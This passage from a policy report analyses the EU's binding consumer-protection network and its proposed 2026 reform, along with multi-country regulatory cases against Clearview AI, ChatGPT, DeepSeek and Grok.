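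The payment trail usually matters more than knowing which AI model the fraudsters used, because freezing an account can save the victim's money. Fraudsters also need some way to receive the money, but if they used a model whose weights anyone can download, its developer may have no record of it. And a prosecutor can usually prove fraud by showing that someone lied to obtain money, without establishing what software they used.

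Tracing payments may not show investigators where the money came from or who runs the fraud. During First Light, Thai police investigating money laundering from romance scams found a 20-year-old suspect whose digital wallet had processed more than $122.5 million in ten months. The launderers had swapped the funds between cryptocurrencies to obscure their origin. A frozen account may also belong to a recruit who has never met the people in charge.

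An AI provider's records could then help if the fraudsters used a service it runs. Payment details and login addresses might identify an account holder, and one account's history might connect frauds that looked unrelated to police in different countries. The records could also reveal people the fraudsters were preparing to approach, so police could warn them. The records would be less useful if the fraudsters had opened the account with a stolen identity or the provider had already deleted the relevant data.

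The FTC already obtains similar records for foreign authorities from other kinds of company. In 2014 it went to court to get evidence from Aegis Mobile, an American company, for Canada's Competition Bureau, which was pursuing Canadian wireless companies over deceptive advertising. The court granted the order, though viagogo's lawyers later cited the decision as an example of a court narrowing a demand because of its burden. According to the FTC, the Canadian authority later obtained more than $24 million in refunds. An American AI provider could also hold evidence of someone else's deception, as Aegis did.

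The provider's records matter most if the authority suspects the provider itself of unsafe deployment. To find out whether a voice-cloning company ignored repeated warnings about fraud, for instance, investigators would need its complaint files and internal messages. That inquiry could take months. In an ordinary fraud case, investigators could first ask the bank to freeze the money, then ask the AI provider to preserve its records while they prepare a formal request.

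## The European Union's binding network

In most of the cases above, an authority asked for help that its foreign counterpart could refuse. Consumer authorities in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) have much less freedom to refuse one another. Regulation 2017/2394, usually called the CPC Regulation, obliges them to gather evidence for one another and to stop traders in their own countries from harming consumers in others. The EU adopted it in December 2017, and it has applied since 17 January 2020, when it replaced a narrower regulation from 2004.

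In November 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed replacing the 2017 regulation as well. Under the proposal, the Commission itself would investigate and fine traders in the largest cases.

### What one authority must do for another

Suppose all three countries in the earlier example of the worthless subscription belong to the EU. Under Article 11, the authority in C, where the customers live, can ask the authority in B for the payment company's records. B's authority has 30 days to reply unless the two authorities agree otherwise. If it does not already have the records, it must investigate to get them.

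Under Article 12, the authority in C can then ask the authority in A, where the trader is based, to end the practice. The authority in A chooses the measures and must take them within six months, unless it gives specific reasons for needing longer. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2024) explains that C can also send the same kind of request to a country where the trader merely keeps assets. With these requests, C does not have to enforce a decision abroad, because A's authority acts at home under national law that implements the same European rules.

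Article 14 lists the grounds on which an authority may refuse to take action, for instance that a court in its country is already hearing a case about the same infringement, or that it has investigated and found no infringement. When two authorities disagree about a refusal, either can ask the Commission for an opinion. A shortage of staff is not a listed ground, although it is one of the main practical obstacles to cooperation. Authorities with fewer resources process cases more slowly, and their information may be less useful by the time they send it.

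These duties would achieve little if some authorities lacked the power to carry them out, so Article 9 requires every country to give its authorities a minimum set of powers. The investigative powers include obtaining documents, making test purchases and inspecting premises. Authorities can also ask banks and domain registrars for information that identifies a trader, according to the European Commission's *Consumer protection cooperation regulation*. The enforcement powers include accepting a trader's promises, ordering it to stop, having a website taken down and imposing fines.

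Each country still decides how its authority may use these powers, and some powers have proved hard to use. Authorities told the Commission's researchers that taking down a website involved lengthy procedures and that they might need the police for an inspection. Some authorities had never used certain powers.

### From an alert to a penalty

An authority that suspects a practice may be harming people elsewhere can post an alert on a computer system that the Commission manages, and can ask authorities in other countries to check for the same practice. Articles 26 to 28 set out the different kinds of alert. Article 27 opens the system to outside bodies that a government or the Commission has authorised, including consumer organisations, trade associations and European Consumer Centres, which advise people about purchases from other European countries.

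Only about half of these outside bodies use the system. Some prefer to contact an authority directly, some have had nothing relevant to report, and others find the procedure complicated or do not know enough about the trader. Authorities complain that alerts can be too numerous to handle and sometimes omit even the trader's name.

In the largest cases, several authorities can investigate one trader together in a coordinated action under Articles 15 to 25. The procedure applies to a "widespread infringement", as defined in Article 3. An unlawful practice qualifies if it may harm consumers in at least two member states other than the one where it originated, where the trader is based, or where the evidence or assets are. It also qualifies if the same trader is using it in at least three member states at once.

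A widespread infringement has a "Union dimension" if it harms consumers in at least two thirds of the member states (18 of 27) that together have at least two thirds of the EU's population. A misleading payment screen in a popular app would easily qualify. The definition also covers practices likely to cause harm, so authorities do not have to wait for losses.

An action of this size goes through four main stages:

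1. If the Commission reasonably suspects such an infringement, it alerts the network, and national authorities have one month to examine the evidence and decide whether to launch an action (Article 17).
2. The participating authorities agree on an investigation plan and write a common position, which is their joint legal assessment of what the trader is doing wrong (Article 19).
3. The trader receives the common position and can offer commitments, meaning promises to change its practices. Talks usually continue until the authorities are satisfied (Article 20).
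4. If the trader offers too little or breaks its promises, the authorities can take coordinated enforcement measures, including penalties (Article 21).

The regulation sets no overall deadline for finishing an action. The Commission coordinates, but neither it nor the network can fine anyone, so each authority has to act under its own national law at the last stage.

### Airlines and booking sites

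The first very large coordinated action concerned flights cancelled during the COVID-19 pandemic. Airlines operated 88% fewer flights in the EU in April 2020 than in April 2019, and an estimated 50 million tickets were cancelled between March and May. Many airlines told passengers little about their rights, and many passengers had no proper choice between a refund and a new booking. The network raised these problems with 16 major airlines.

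Fifteen of the 16 airlines agreed to everything the network asked for. The European Commission credits the action with getting all 16 to offer cash for unused vouchers that they had imposed on passengers. The airlines still had large refund backlogs, but the action gave them a reason to clear these faster, and some improved their procedures more than they had promised. The network then opened an action against the intermediaries that sell airline tickets.

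Authorities, airlines and consumer organisations all told researchers that the action had worked. Some of the refunds would probably have come anyway as travel recovered and airlines had more cash. But the agreement to replace vouchers with money was a specific change that passengers could use, and a small country acting alone would have struggled to get it from 16 airlines. The speed of the action was less impressive, and the Commission cites the cancellations as an example of a crisis for which the network's procedures were too inflexible.

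The network's actions against three large accommodation booking platforms also ended in commitments, with no coordinated penalty. The platforms agreed to present offers, discounts and prices more clearly and to distinguish professional hosts from private ones. They liked having one point of contact for the whole EU but thought the procedure took too long. They acknowledged causing part of the delay themselves, because several of their departments had to approve each commitment. In their view, the network's main difficulty was finding terms that every authority involved could accept.

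In another case, the authorities negotiated commitments with a trader, checked whether it was keeping them, and found additional breaches. Several months or years can pass between the start of an action and such a check, and consumers remain exposed to the practice in the meantime. The Commission described the case without naming the trader, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the delay was the trader's fault.

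### Effects on other companies

The network has limited staff and can pursue only a few traders at a time, so its effect depends largely on whether their competitors change too. Five leading car rental companies adopted the measures they had agreed with the network, and other large companies followed. Smaller firms and intermediaries that worked in only one country, often in tourist areas, seemed to take less notice. A 2014 common position on in-app purchases had a wider effect. App stores and game developers both began giving clearer information about what players could buy and what it cost.

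Results in online retail were weaker. AliExpress, the Chinese-owned marketplace, made EU-wide commitments covering its own practices and those of its sellers. But most authorities saw changes only at companies the network had pursued directly, even though the commitments were public. Industry representatives thought other traders had probably never heard of the commitments.

The network's sweeps suggest that violations are still common. In 2021, authorities checked 223 websites for misleading consumer reviews and found problems on 55%. They also found problems on 36% of 118 websites selling consumer credit. During the pandemic, two quick screenings for scams each found problems on just over 30% of sites, while an in-depth sweep found them on 76.9%. The deeper check may have uncovered more, or authorities may have chosen more suspicious sites for it. The published results cover different markets,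 so they cannot show whether compliance has improved since the regulation took effect.

Authorities disagree about how much the network deters traders. The European Commission received answers on this from authorities in 20 member states. Those in 11 states thought the network had a deterrent effect, while the rest were unsure or thought the effect was limited. Several doubted that traders knew much about the network.

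The Commission's evaluation relies heavily on such opinions. It describes the evidence on how authorities used their powers as limited, and it gives no totals for how many requests authorities sent, how many they refused or how long the answers took. Without those totals, it is impossible to tell how often authorities meet the 30-day and six-month limits. The Commission runs the system through which authorities exchange information, so it could presumably compile better figures than a voluntary network could.

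Authorities regard the network as more effective than bilateral agreements between individual countries. Even those that want major reform are not asking to return to voluntary cooperation.

### Why no one had paid a coordinated fine

By July 2024, authorities had never imposed coordinated penalties under Article 21, preferring to negotiate. Negotiation can work well, as the airline refunds suggest, but a trader has less reason to hurry if the network has never imposed a fine after negotiations failed. A company earning €1 million a month from an illegal subscription design would make €24 million during two years of talks, and would pay no penalty if the talks ended in a promise to stop. The European Commission reported that some companies used delaying tactics or dealt with only part of the authorities' concerns.

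The Commission attributes the lack of penalties to the difficulty of coordinating them. Countries have different legal traditions and do not all interpret the rules the same way. Authorities can agree that a trader should change its website and still disagree about whether to fine it, how large the fine should be and which of them should collect it.

The fines were also fairly new. A 2019 directive required member states to allow fines in coordinated cases, with a maximum of at least 4% of the trader's turnover in the countries concerned. Member states had to apply the directive only from May 2022, about two years before the Commission reported. Many of the actions in the Commission's report were older, so the absence of penalties in those cases does not show that the new fines are useless.

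### Complaints from consumer groups and traders

BEUC, the umbrella group for European consumer organisations, is wary of relying on commitments. Its *Modernising Consumer Protection Enforcement in the EU* (2025) warns that traders may use informal talks to delay action or avoid broader changes. BEUC is also doubtful about fines, which powerful companies often treat as a cost of doing business, and suggests that blocking access to a platform or demanding compensation can be more effective. Its caution about fines is useful, because a fine paid to a government does not compensate someone who lost €40 to a subscription trap.

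Consumer organisations also want a larger role in the process. In *Now is the time to strengthen cooperation for better enforcement* (2026), BEUC and the network of European Consumer Centres (ECC-Net) ask the EU to use the revision to strengthen and structure cooperation with groups like theirs. Euroconsumers objects in its *CPC Network Position Paper* (2026) that authorities have no duty to tell consumer organisations what happens to the alerts those organisations submit. It says traders can exploit this silence to obstruct private lawsuits. It also criticises the gap between active and passive national authorities, which leaves people in different countries with different protection under the same rules.

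Traders thought it unfair that a company that voluntarily joins the talks and makes commitments can still face a national authority acting on its own. Some industry representatives said this discourages companies from cooperating. Consumer organisations pointed out that a coordinated action usually covers one or a few traders while others continue the same practice. They wanted the network to deal with whole industries at once.

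Retailers and consumer groups nevertheless agree on much of the remedy. Euroconsumers wants the Commission to have direct enforcement powers. EuroCommerce's *Recommendations for the revision of the CPC Regulation* (2026), from an association of European retailers, calls for faster procedures, a stronger mandate for the Commission in certain EU-wide cases, and a way to suspend a trader's access to the EU market temporarily. Established retailers would benefit commercially from stricter enforcement against foreign sellers that ignore the rules. Even so, agreement between two groups that often oppose each other makes the complaints about slowness more credible.

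### What the Commission proposed in November 2026

The Commission had signalled the change a year earlier, when it promised in its 2030 Consumer Agenda of November 2025 to assess whether to centralise enforcement in specific cases (SCL, *European Commission presents 2030 Consumer Agenda*). At a European Parliament hearing in April 2026, a senior official asked for powers to fine companies and suspend digital platforms (Newman, 2026, *EU regulators seek more powers to enforce consumer protection laws*).

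On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a new CPC Regulation, numbered COM(2026) 1120, to replace the one from 2017. The main changes, as EUbusiness' *New EU rules on consumer fairness to protect consumers online* (2026) and the European Commission describe them, are these:

| | Current regulation | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement in the largest cases | National authorities, with the Commission coordinating | The Commission could investigate and fine traders directly |
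| Maximum fine in those cases | At least 4% of turnover in the member states concerned | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover when the Commission imposes it |
| Time limits in coordinated actions | One month to decide on a launch, no overall deadline | Time limits for key steps |
| Traders based outside the EU | No general duty to appoint a representative | Must appoint a legal representative in the EU |

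Each change responds to a problem that the Commission reported in 2024. The suspension power that the official asked for in April is not in the Commission's summary of the proposal.

The two maximum fines can differ by more than their percentages do. If a company has worldwide turnover of €10 billion, including €2 billion from the member states where it broke the law, a country with a 4% ceiling could fine it at most €80 million, while the Commission could fine it up to €600 million. For a company that sells only in those member states, the Commission's maximum would be only 50% higher than the country's. The higher ceiling is therefore aimed mainly at large multinational companies.

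Putting one institution in charge may matter more than the size of the fine, because the Commission could decide without waiting for authorities in 18 or more countries to agree on terms. The new deadlines should help in cases that stay with national authorities, if those authorities have enough staff to meet them. The Commission also wants to improve how authorities coordinate penalties, such as when they must collect fines in several countries.

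The required representative addresses a difficulty that most authorities reported. In 2021, 12% of EU consumers bought something from a trader outside the Union, but some authorities seemed reluctant to pursue companies with no European office. A representative would give them someone to contact inside the EU. The FTC had no equivalent contact in the United States when it mailed its subpoena to Saint-Gobain in Paris. A marketplace or app developer that wants to keep its European customers has reason to appoint a representative, but a fraudster does not, and even an honest representative may hold none of the company's money.

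Along with the proposal, the Commission published an impact assessment and an estimate that its new consumer rules would save people in the EU up to €13.7 billion a year, or about €30 for each of the EU's 450 million consumers. The estimate covers both the enforcement changes and a separate proposal for new rules on traders' conduct, so it does not show how much consumers would gain from central enforcement alone.

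### Why the new powers depend on a second law

The separate proposal, the Digital Fairness Act, would restrict practices such as dark patterns and addictive design. It also concerns the enforcement of Europe's general ban on unfair commercial practices. That ban is currently in a directive, which requires each member state to pass its own law. A trader that misleads customers in Italy and Poland therefore breaks an Italian law and a Polish one, and the Commission has no power to enforce either.

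An EU regulation binds traders directly, without a national law to implement it. The proposed act would turn the directive on unfair practices into a regulation, replacing 27 national versions with one text. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) calls this a "legal precondition" for central enforcement. In April, Brandstätter's *EU mulls change in key consumer protection law to strengthen enforcement* (2026) reported that the Commission was considering the switch for this reason.

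The two proposals therefore complement each other. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 30(4) of the act lets the Commission enforce it against widespread infringements with a Union dimension, using the procedure in the new CPC Regulation. Article 35(6) contains the 6% fine. If legislators adopted the CPC proposal but left the unfair practices rules in a directive, the Commission would have a procedure for enforcing consumer law but could not use it against most misleading advertising. National authorities would still enforce other consumer rules that remain in directives, such as the right to withdraw from an online purchase.

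The Commission says its new powers are for very large cases. But many popular websites and apps operate throughout the EU and could meet the two-thirds test for a Union dimension. How often the Commission steps in will depend on any further conditions in the CPC text and on how many investigators it has.

A single text should also help national authorities. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) suggests that it may reduce conflicting interpretations and strengthen cross-border enforcement, particularly alongside the CPC reform. National courts would still sometimes disagree about how words such as "manipulate" apply to particular designs.

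CCIA's *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules Despite Commission's Recent Pledge* (2026), from a trade association for technology companies, argues that the act duplicates rules the EU already has. Retail associations asked legislators to focus on effective enforcement and real gaps in the law, and to avoid new burdens on businesses that already comply, according to EUbusiness' *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Legislators could respond by weakening the new rules of conduct but keeping the conversion into a regulation, which the Commission needs for enforcement.

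Both proposals must pass the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote. Neither body had taken a position when the proposals came out. Parliament's consumer protection committee had scheduled a hearing on the CPC revision for 25 February 2026, and ministers welcomed the Commission's plan for a Digital Fairness Act on 26 February, but these events did not commit anyone to the text that followed.

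The Commission proposed the current regulation on 25 May 2016, and legislators adopted it almost 19 months later. At the same pace, the new laws would pass around the middle of 2028. The Digital Fairness Act would then apply 12 months after entering into force, so the Commission might not open its first case under it until 2029.

### What a duty to cooperate left unsolved

Unlike the voluntary ICPEN, the European network is binding. If a lack of legal authority were the main obstacle to cooperation, the network should have removed most of that obstacle, and to some extent it did. Its authorities obtained changes from large companies that few of them could have obtained alone.

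The remaining problems are mostly about incentives and capacity. An authority that leads a case against a multinational company pays for much of the work, while consumers in every other member state share the benefit, so each authority would do better if another one led. The regulation can require an authority to answer a request, but it cannot easily get a small office to volunteer to lead a very difficult investigation. Some authorities do not take an active part in coordinated actions, mainly because they lack resources or consider the case irrelevant to their country.

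Agreement is also harder to reach when more authorities are involved. A request from C to A involves two, but a coordinated action may involve more than 18, and all those taking part must accept the common position. As more countries join, the pressure on the trader grows, but so does the number of officials who can ask for changes to the draft. The Commission's answer is to let one institution decide. Countries that cooperate on AI outside the EU have no equivalent institution, so they would need another way to share the cost of large investigations and settle disagreements.

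The Commission's diagnosis warrants some caution because the Commission evaluated a system in which it could only coordinate, then proposed more power for itself. It did commission an outside study, and consumer groups and retailers reached similar conclusions. But while most of the evidence shows that the present network is slow and rarely punishes anyone, it doesn't show that the Commission would be faster. Large companies can afford to contest large fines in court, and the Commission would have to prove its cases in more detail than it needs to negotiate a promise.

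There is also a reasonable case for keeping enforcement national. The EU could first find out whether the existing fines work when authorities use them together. It could also pay for more investigators in the weakest authorities, which would help with small local traders as well as multinational ones. Local traders have responded least to coordinated actions, and the Commission would have little reason to pursue a car rental office on one island. National authorities also know the language a trader uses with its customers, which matters in disputes over whether an advertisement misleads.

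Central powers could even weaken national ones if governments treated them as a reason to cut national authorities' budgets. If the Commission declined to act against a company, whether for lack of staff or because of a trade dispute with the company's home country, consumers would need national authorities that could still take the case. In 2016 the German think tank cep raised a related concern about the proposal that became the current regulation. It wanted national authorities to be able to opt out of a coordinated procedure and protect their own consumers if the procedure caused unreasonable delay.

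These arguments are strongest for practices that vary between countries or affect only a few of them, and weaker when a company uses the same design everywhere and can outspend any single authority. Even with ten more investigators, an authority as small as Finland's would be no match for a global platform. The Commission's proposal seems justified for such cases, as long as national authorities can still act when the Commission does not.

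## What happened when several countries investigated AI products

Press reports use the word "cooperation" for three different arrangements. In a joint investigation, authorities share the work of finding the facts, as Canada and Australia did with Ashley Madison. In parallel investigations, each authority runs its own case against the same company, and the authorities may exchange a great deal of information or none. In a joint public statement, authorities publish a shared view of what companies should do, without investigating anyone. All three appear in the cases of Clearview AI, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok. Data protection authorities and online safety regulators did most of the work in these cases, and consumer authorities had a smaller part.

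### Clearview AI

Clearview, an American company, built a database of faces from pictures on the internet and charges police forces to search it. Privacy authorities objected that it had collected people's biometric data without consent or any other legal basis.

Two of the investigations were joint. In one, Canada's federal privacy commissioner and the commissioners of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta concluded in February 2021 that Clearview had broken their laws. The company had stopped selling in Canada in 2020 but would not agree to delete Canadians' images. The UK's privacy authority (the ICO) and its Australian counterpart opened the other in July 2020. They gathered facts together but reached separate decisions. Australia ordered Clearview to delete Australians' images, and in May 2022 the ICO fined the company about £7.5 million and ordered it to delete British residents' data.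 In August 2024 the Australian commissioner decided to take no further action, although the order still stood.

Clearview had no office in the EU, so no single authority had the lead and national authorities acted in parallel. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because the company had not shown that it was complying, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. These penalties total almost €96 million. Clearview called the Dutch decision unenforceable, saying it had no place of business and no customers in the EU. Such fines are hard to collect abroad because the Hague convention on foreign judgments does not ordinarily cover them. Vlačihová, in *60 miliard tváří*, treats the company as a test of Europe's tools for enforcing privacy rights and thinks the test is going badly.

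Clearview did contest the British fine in court. In 2023 a tribunal found that the ICO had no jurisdiction over the company, and in October 2025 a higher tribunal partly reversed that ruling. The Court of Appeal began a three-day hearing on 19 October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). By then, more than four years after the fine, the courts had not settled whether the ICO had the power to impose it.

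British privacy law covers a company abroad if its use of data relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK. Clearview denies that it monitors anyone. According to Privacy International, a campaign group that supports the ICO in the case, the company also argues that its work for foreign police and security agencies falls outside British law. The group replies that only governments, not their private suppliers, can claim that protection. If Clearview won on this point, a company could put British residents' faces in a database for foreign police without answering to the British regulator.

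The order to delete data may worry Clearview more than the fine. Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, reports Clearview's claim that such an order could end its business. A photograph rarely shows where the person in it lives, so the company may be unable to remove British residents without removing many other people.

Clearview AI can still sell its technology in the United States, its home market. Cushing and Masnick write in *Clearview stories* that US immigration enforcement spends heavily on it. Americans whose photographs the company used have also had difficulty getting compensation. Law360 reports in *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift* that a federal appeals court threw out a class settlement with "meager" benefits because nobody representing the nationwide class had agreed to it.

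### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, before the company had an office in the EU. On 20 March 2023 a data breach let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an inquiry and temporarily banned the service. It alleged that OpenAI had no legal basis for training its models on personal data, told people too little about the practice and did not check users' ages.

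Within weeks, OpenAI had published a privacy notice, let people opt out of having their data used for training and introduced an age check, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The Garante got these changes long before it fined OpenAI.

Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states opened investigations of their own. In April 2023 the European Data Protection Board set up a task force to coordinate them. The task force let the authorities compare their cases, but each authority still had to reach its own decision, so it would be misleading to call this a joint investigation. The task force's report of May 2024 offered only preliminary views.

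In November 2024 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered the company to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. The Court of Rome annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026, without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law.

The court objected that the case belonged to Ireland. Under the GDPR, a company with a main office in the EU deals mainly with that country's data protection authority, an arrangement known as the one-stop shop. Ireland's Data Protection Commission formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary in February 2024, while the Italian case was still open. The Garante then sent Ireland its files on continuing violations and kept those on violations it considered finished. According to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, the court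 rejected that division because the Garante had not yet made a final decision when Ireland took over, so it should have transferred everything. Other national authorities had already sent their files to Ireland.

The one-stop shop spares companies a separate case in every member state, but it also lets a company change its regulator halfway through an investigation by opening an office. PPC Land's *How Europe’s AI privacy rules are being gamed* calls this a structural weakness. The Irish authority may still pursue the original allegations. When the Rome court ruled, three years after the Italian ban, no other European authority had published a final decision about ChatGPT's launch.

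The four Canadian authorities that had investigated Clearview also jointly investigated ChatGPT. They relied on written answers from OpenAI's lawyers, interviews with its employees and their own tests of the models, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). In May 2026 they found that OpenAI had collected too much personal information from public websites and had not obtained valid consent. OpenAI disagreed with most of these findings, but it had already built a tool to mask names, phone numbers and other personal details in its training data.

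The authorities agreed on the facts but disagreed on whether the complaint was resolved. The federal commissioner considered it conditionally resolved. British Columbia and Alberta considered it unresolved, because their laws require consent that OpenAI cannot obtain from everyone whose data it scraped. Quebec considered some issues resolved and others not. Authorities in different countries should expect similar disagreements, since these authorities disagreed within one country over a single investigation.

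The decision also came late, as it concerned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and OpenAI had retired GPT-4 more than a year earlier. The company's promises are more useful to current ChatGPT users. They include clearer notices about training and easier access to personal data, with the last measures due in November 2026. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder* says OpenAI must report every quarter until it has kept all its commitments.

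### DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, became widely known in January 2025 for a free chatbot. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, asked the company what personal data it collected and where it stored the data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante then ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The ban was still in place in March 2026.

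Other privacy authorities acted in parallel. In South Korea, DeepSeek suspended new downloads in February 2025 and resumed them in April after changing its privacy terms. In June 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content because it sent users' data to China, leaving the two companies to decide whether to remove it. Several governments also banned DeepSeek from official devices, but these bans protect government information and do little for consumers.

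Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, brought a different kind of case, objecting that DeepSeek did not properly warn users about hallucinations, meaning false statements that a chatbot presents as fact. According to GALA's *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence*, DeepSeek's only notice, which it had not translated into Italian, described the answers as "for reference only". ECC-Net Italia's *Artificial Intelligence* cites the ordinary rules on unfair commercial practices as the legal basis, so the authority did not need a law about AI.

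Italy's antitrust authority accepted DeepSeek's commitments in December 2025 without finding that DeepSeek had broken the law. The company promised a permanent warning in Italian below the box where users type, an extra warning for legal, medical and financial questions, and an Italian translation of its terms. It also promised to invest in reducing hallucinations. DeepSeek had 90 days to carry out the commitments and, according to The Next Web's *Italy’s antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI*, had to send the authority a compliance report within 120 days.

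The Italian Competition Authority (2026) announced that DeepSeek's warnings were in place by 30 April 2026. It had obtained similar commitments from the French company Mistral and from the Turkish company behind a chatbot service called NOVA AI, and it mentioned no help from a foreign authority in any of the three cases. Anyone who opens the app can check for a warning, but it is much harder to check whether DeepSeek's investment reduced hallucinations. The authority acknowledged that current technology cannot prevent them entirely.

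DeepSeek thus refused to deal with Italy's privacy authority on its terms but accepted the consumer authority's demands. The demands were very different, since a banner is easy to add, while a dispute over the legal basis for using personal data could threaten the service itself. The consumer case also implies that people in Italy were still using DeepSeek despite the ban.

A third Italian authority, the communications regulator, declined to give the opinion that the consumer authority had asked for, because it thought DeepSeek might be an online intermediary under a law that it enforced itself. The consumer authority disagreed and went ahead with the case.

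### Grok's sexualised images

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI and built into the social network X. SpaceX has owned both companies since February 2026. In late December 2025, X added a button for editing images with Grok, including images that other people had posted. Users could also ask Grok's account, in a public thread, to alter a photograph. Many used these features to undress women and children in photographs.

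The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including more than 23,000 of children. Canada's privacy commissioner took no position on these estimates. The commissioner could establish that the harm was happening but not its scale. X told the commissioner that it had removed 126 posts after reports from Canadian users, and xAI had no reliable way to count such images on its separate Grok app and website.

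Regulators opened their cases within weeks of one another:

| Authority | Law | Opened in 2026 | Last reported position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, the UK communications regulator | Online safety | 12 January | Open, narrowed in October |
| Privacy Commissioner of Canada | Privacy | 15 January | Violation found in June, not resolved |
| European Commission | Digital Services Act | 26 January | No outcome by 3 December |
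| ICO (UK) | Privacy | 3 February | Investigation announced |

*EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (Nairametrics, 2026) also mentions regulatory action in Malaysia and Indonesia. These investigations ran in parallel. Ofcom (2026) reported close contact with the ICO, but both are British regulators. The Canadian commissioner relied on the companies' submissions and on public sources.

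Each law covered a different part of the same product. Ofcom could investigate X, where users share images with one another, but not the creation of illegal images on the separate Grok service, because British online safety law generally does not cover what a chatbot generates for one user alone. The Canadian commissioner examined every version of Grok. The European Commission's case, described in its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), is about whether X assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its platform. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that X had published three annual risk reports without assessing Grok in any of them.

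In Canada, X and xAI blamed "adversarial users" who had evaded their safeguards, and argued that users bore the main responsibility for what they generated. The commissioner treated the problem as unsafe deployment rather than AI misuse. The companies were accountable for the images because they had built the tool, hosted it and offered it commercially, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). The finding applied to them even though they were located in the United States, because they had millions of users in Canada and earned money there.

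X first limited the tool to paying subscribers and then, under pressure from European regulators, announced further measures, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X over sexually explicit images*. Canada's privacy commissioner recommended that the companies suspend the tool until proper safeguards were ready, Narcity's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* reported. The companies agreed to only some of the recommendations, according to BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes*.

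The commissioner found in June that X and xAI had added several layers of safeguards but had not shown that these worked. Dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician were still accessible on Grok's website that same week, according to a *Wired* investigation described in Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). The companies have promised quarterly reports and independent audits until they solve the problem. The commissioner has to rely on such promises because Canadian law gives the office no power to issue orders, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026).

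The British case has moved slowly. Ofcom found that unverified accounts could sometimes get past X's age checks and reach pornography, and X fixed this immediately. On 14 October, Ofcom set aside the parts of its case about children's access to harmful material to concentrate on illegal content, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Ofcom said the access problem was not directly related to the reports about Grok that prompted the investigation.

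Others went to court over Grok. In July the British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to order xAI to build permanent safeguards into the chatbot (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). On 23 November the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon (Barmann, 2026, *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*) sued X and SpaceX in the companies' home country. They argue that the companies harmed consumers by avoiding safeguards when designing and launching Grok (AsiaOne, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images*).

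### How much evidence crossed a border

| | Clearview AI | ChatGPT | DeepSeek | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm alleged | Collecting faces without consent | Training on personal data without consent or a legal basis | Poor data protection, weak warnings about false output | Sexualised images of real people |
| Law used | Privacy | Privacy | Privacy and consumer | Privacy and online safety, plus US state lawsuits |
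| Authorities | UK with Australia, four in Canada, several in the EU | Italy and others in the EU, four in Canada | Italy (privacy and consumer), South Korea, Berlin | UK, Canada, European Commission and others |
| Evidence shared between countries | Between the UK and Australia | European files sent to Ireland | None announced in the consumer case | None listed in Canada's findings |
| Outcome | Fines and deletion orders, British fine in dispute | Italian fine annulled, commitments in Canada | Italian ban, commitments to the consumer authority | Violation found in Canada, EU case open |
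| Compliance abroad | Left Canada, little sign of deletion | Substantial changes to the product | Warnings added in Italy | New safeguards, effectiveness unproven |

In the clearest transfer of evidence across borders, ChatGPT files went to Ireland because binding European law decided who should handle the case. The other three cases included nothing like the FTC's help to Canada in the Abika case.

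One likely reason is that these authorities could question the companies directly. Few fraudsters would answer a regulator's questions, but OpenAI, X and xAI all gave the Canadian commissioner written answers.

Direct questioning is weak because the company decides how much to look for. When xAI told Canada that it could not count the harmful images on its service, the commissioner had no easy way to check. The FTC could have sent xAI a legal demand under the SAFE WEB Act if Canada had asked and the request had passed the Act's similarity test.

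### Joint statements and network activity

On 23 February 2026, 61 authorities issued the *Joint Statement on AI-Generated Imagery and the Protection of Privacy*. They expressed concern about systems that create realistic images of identifiable people without their consent, particularly systems built into social media. According to the EDPB's *AI-generated imagery and protection of privacy*, the statement was coordinated by an enforcement group within the Global Privacy Assembly, a worldwide association of data protection authorities.

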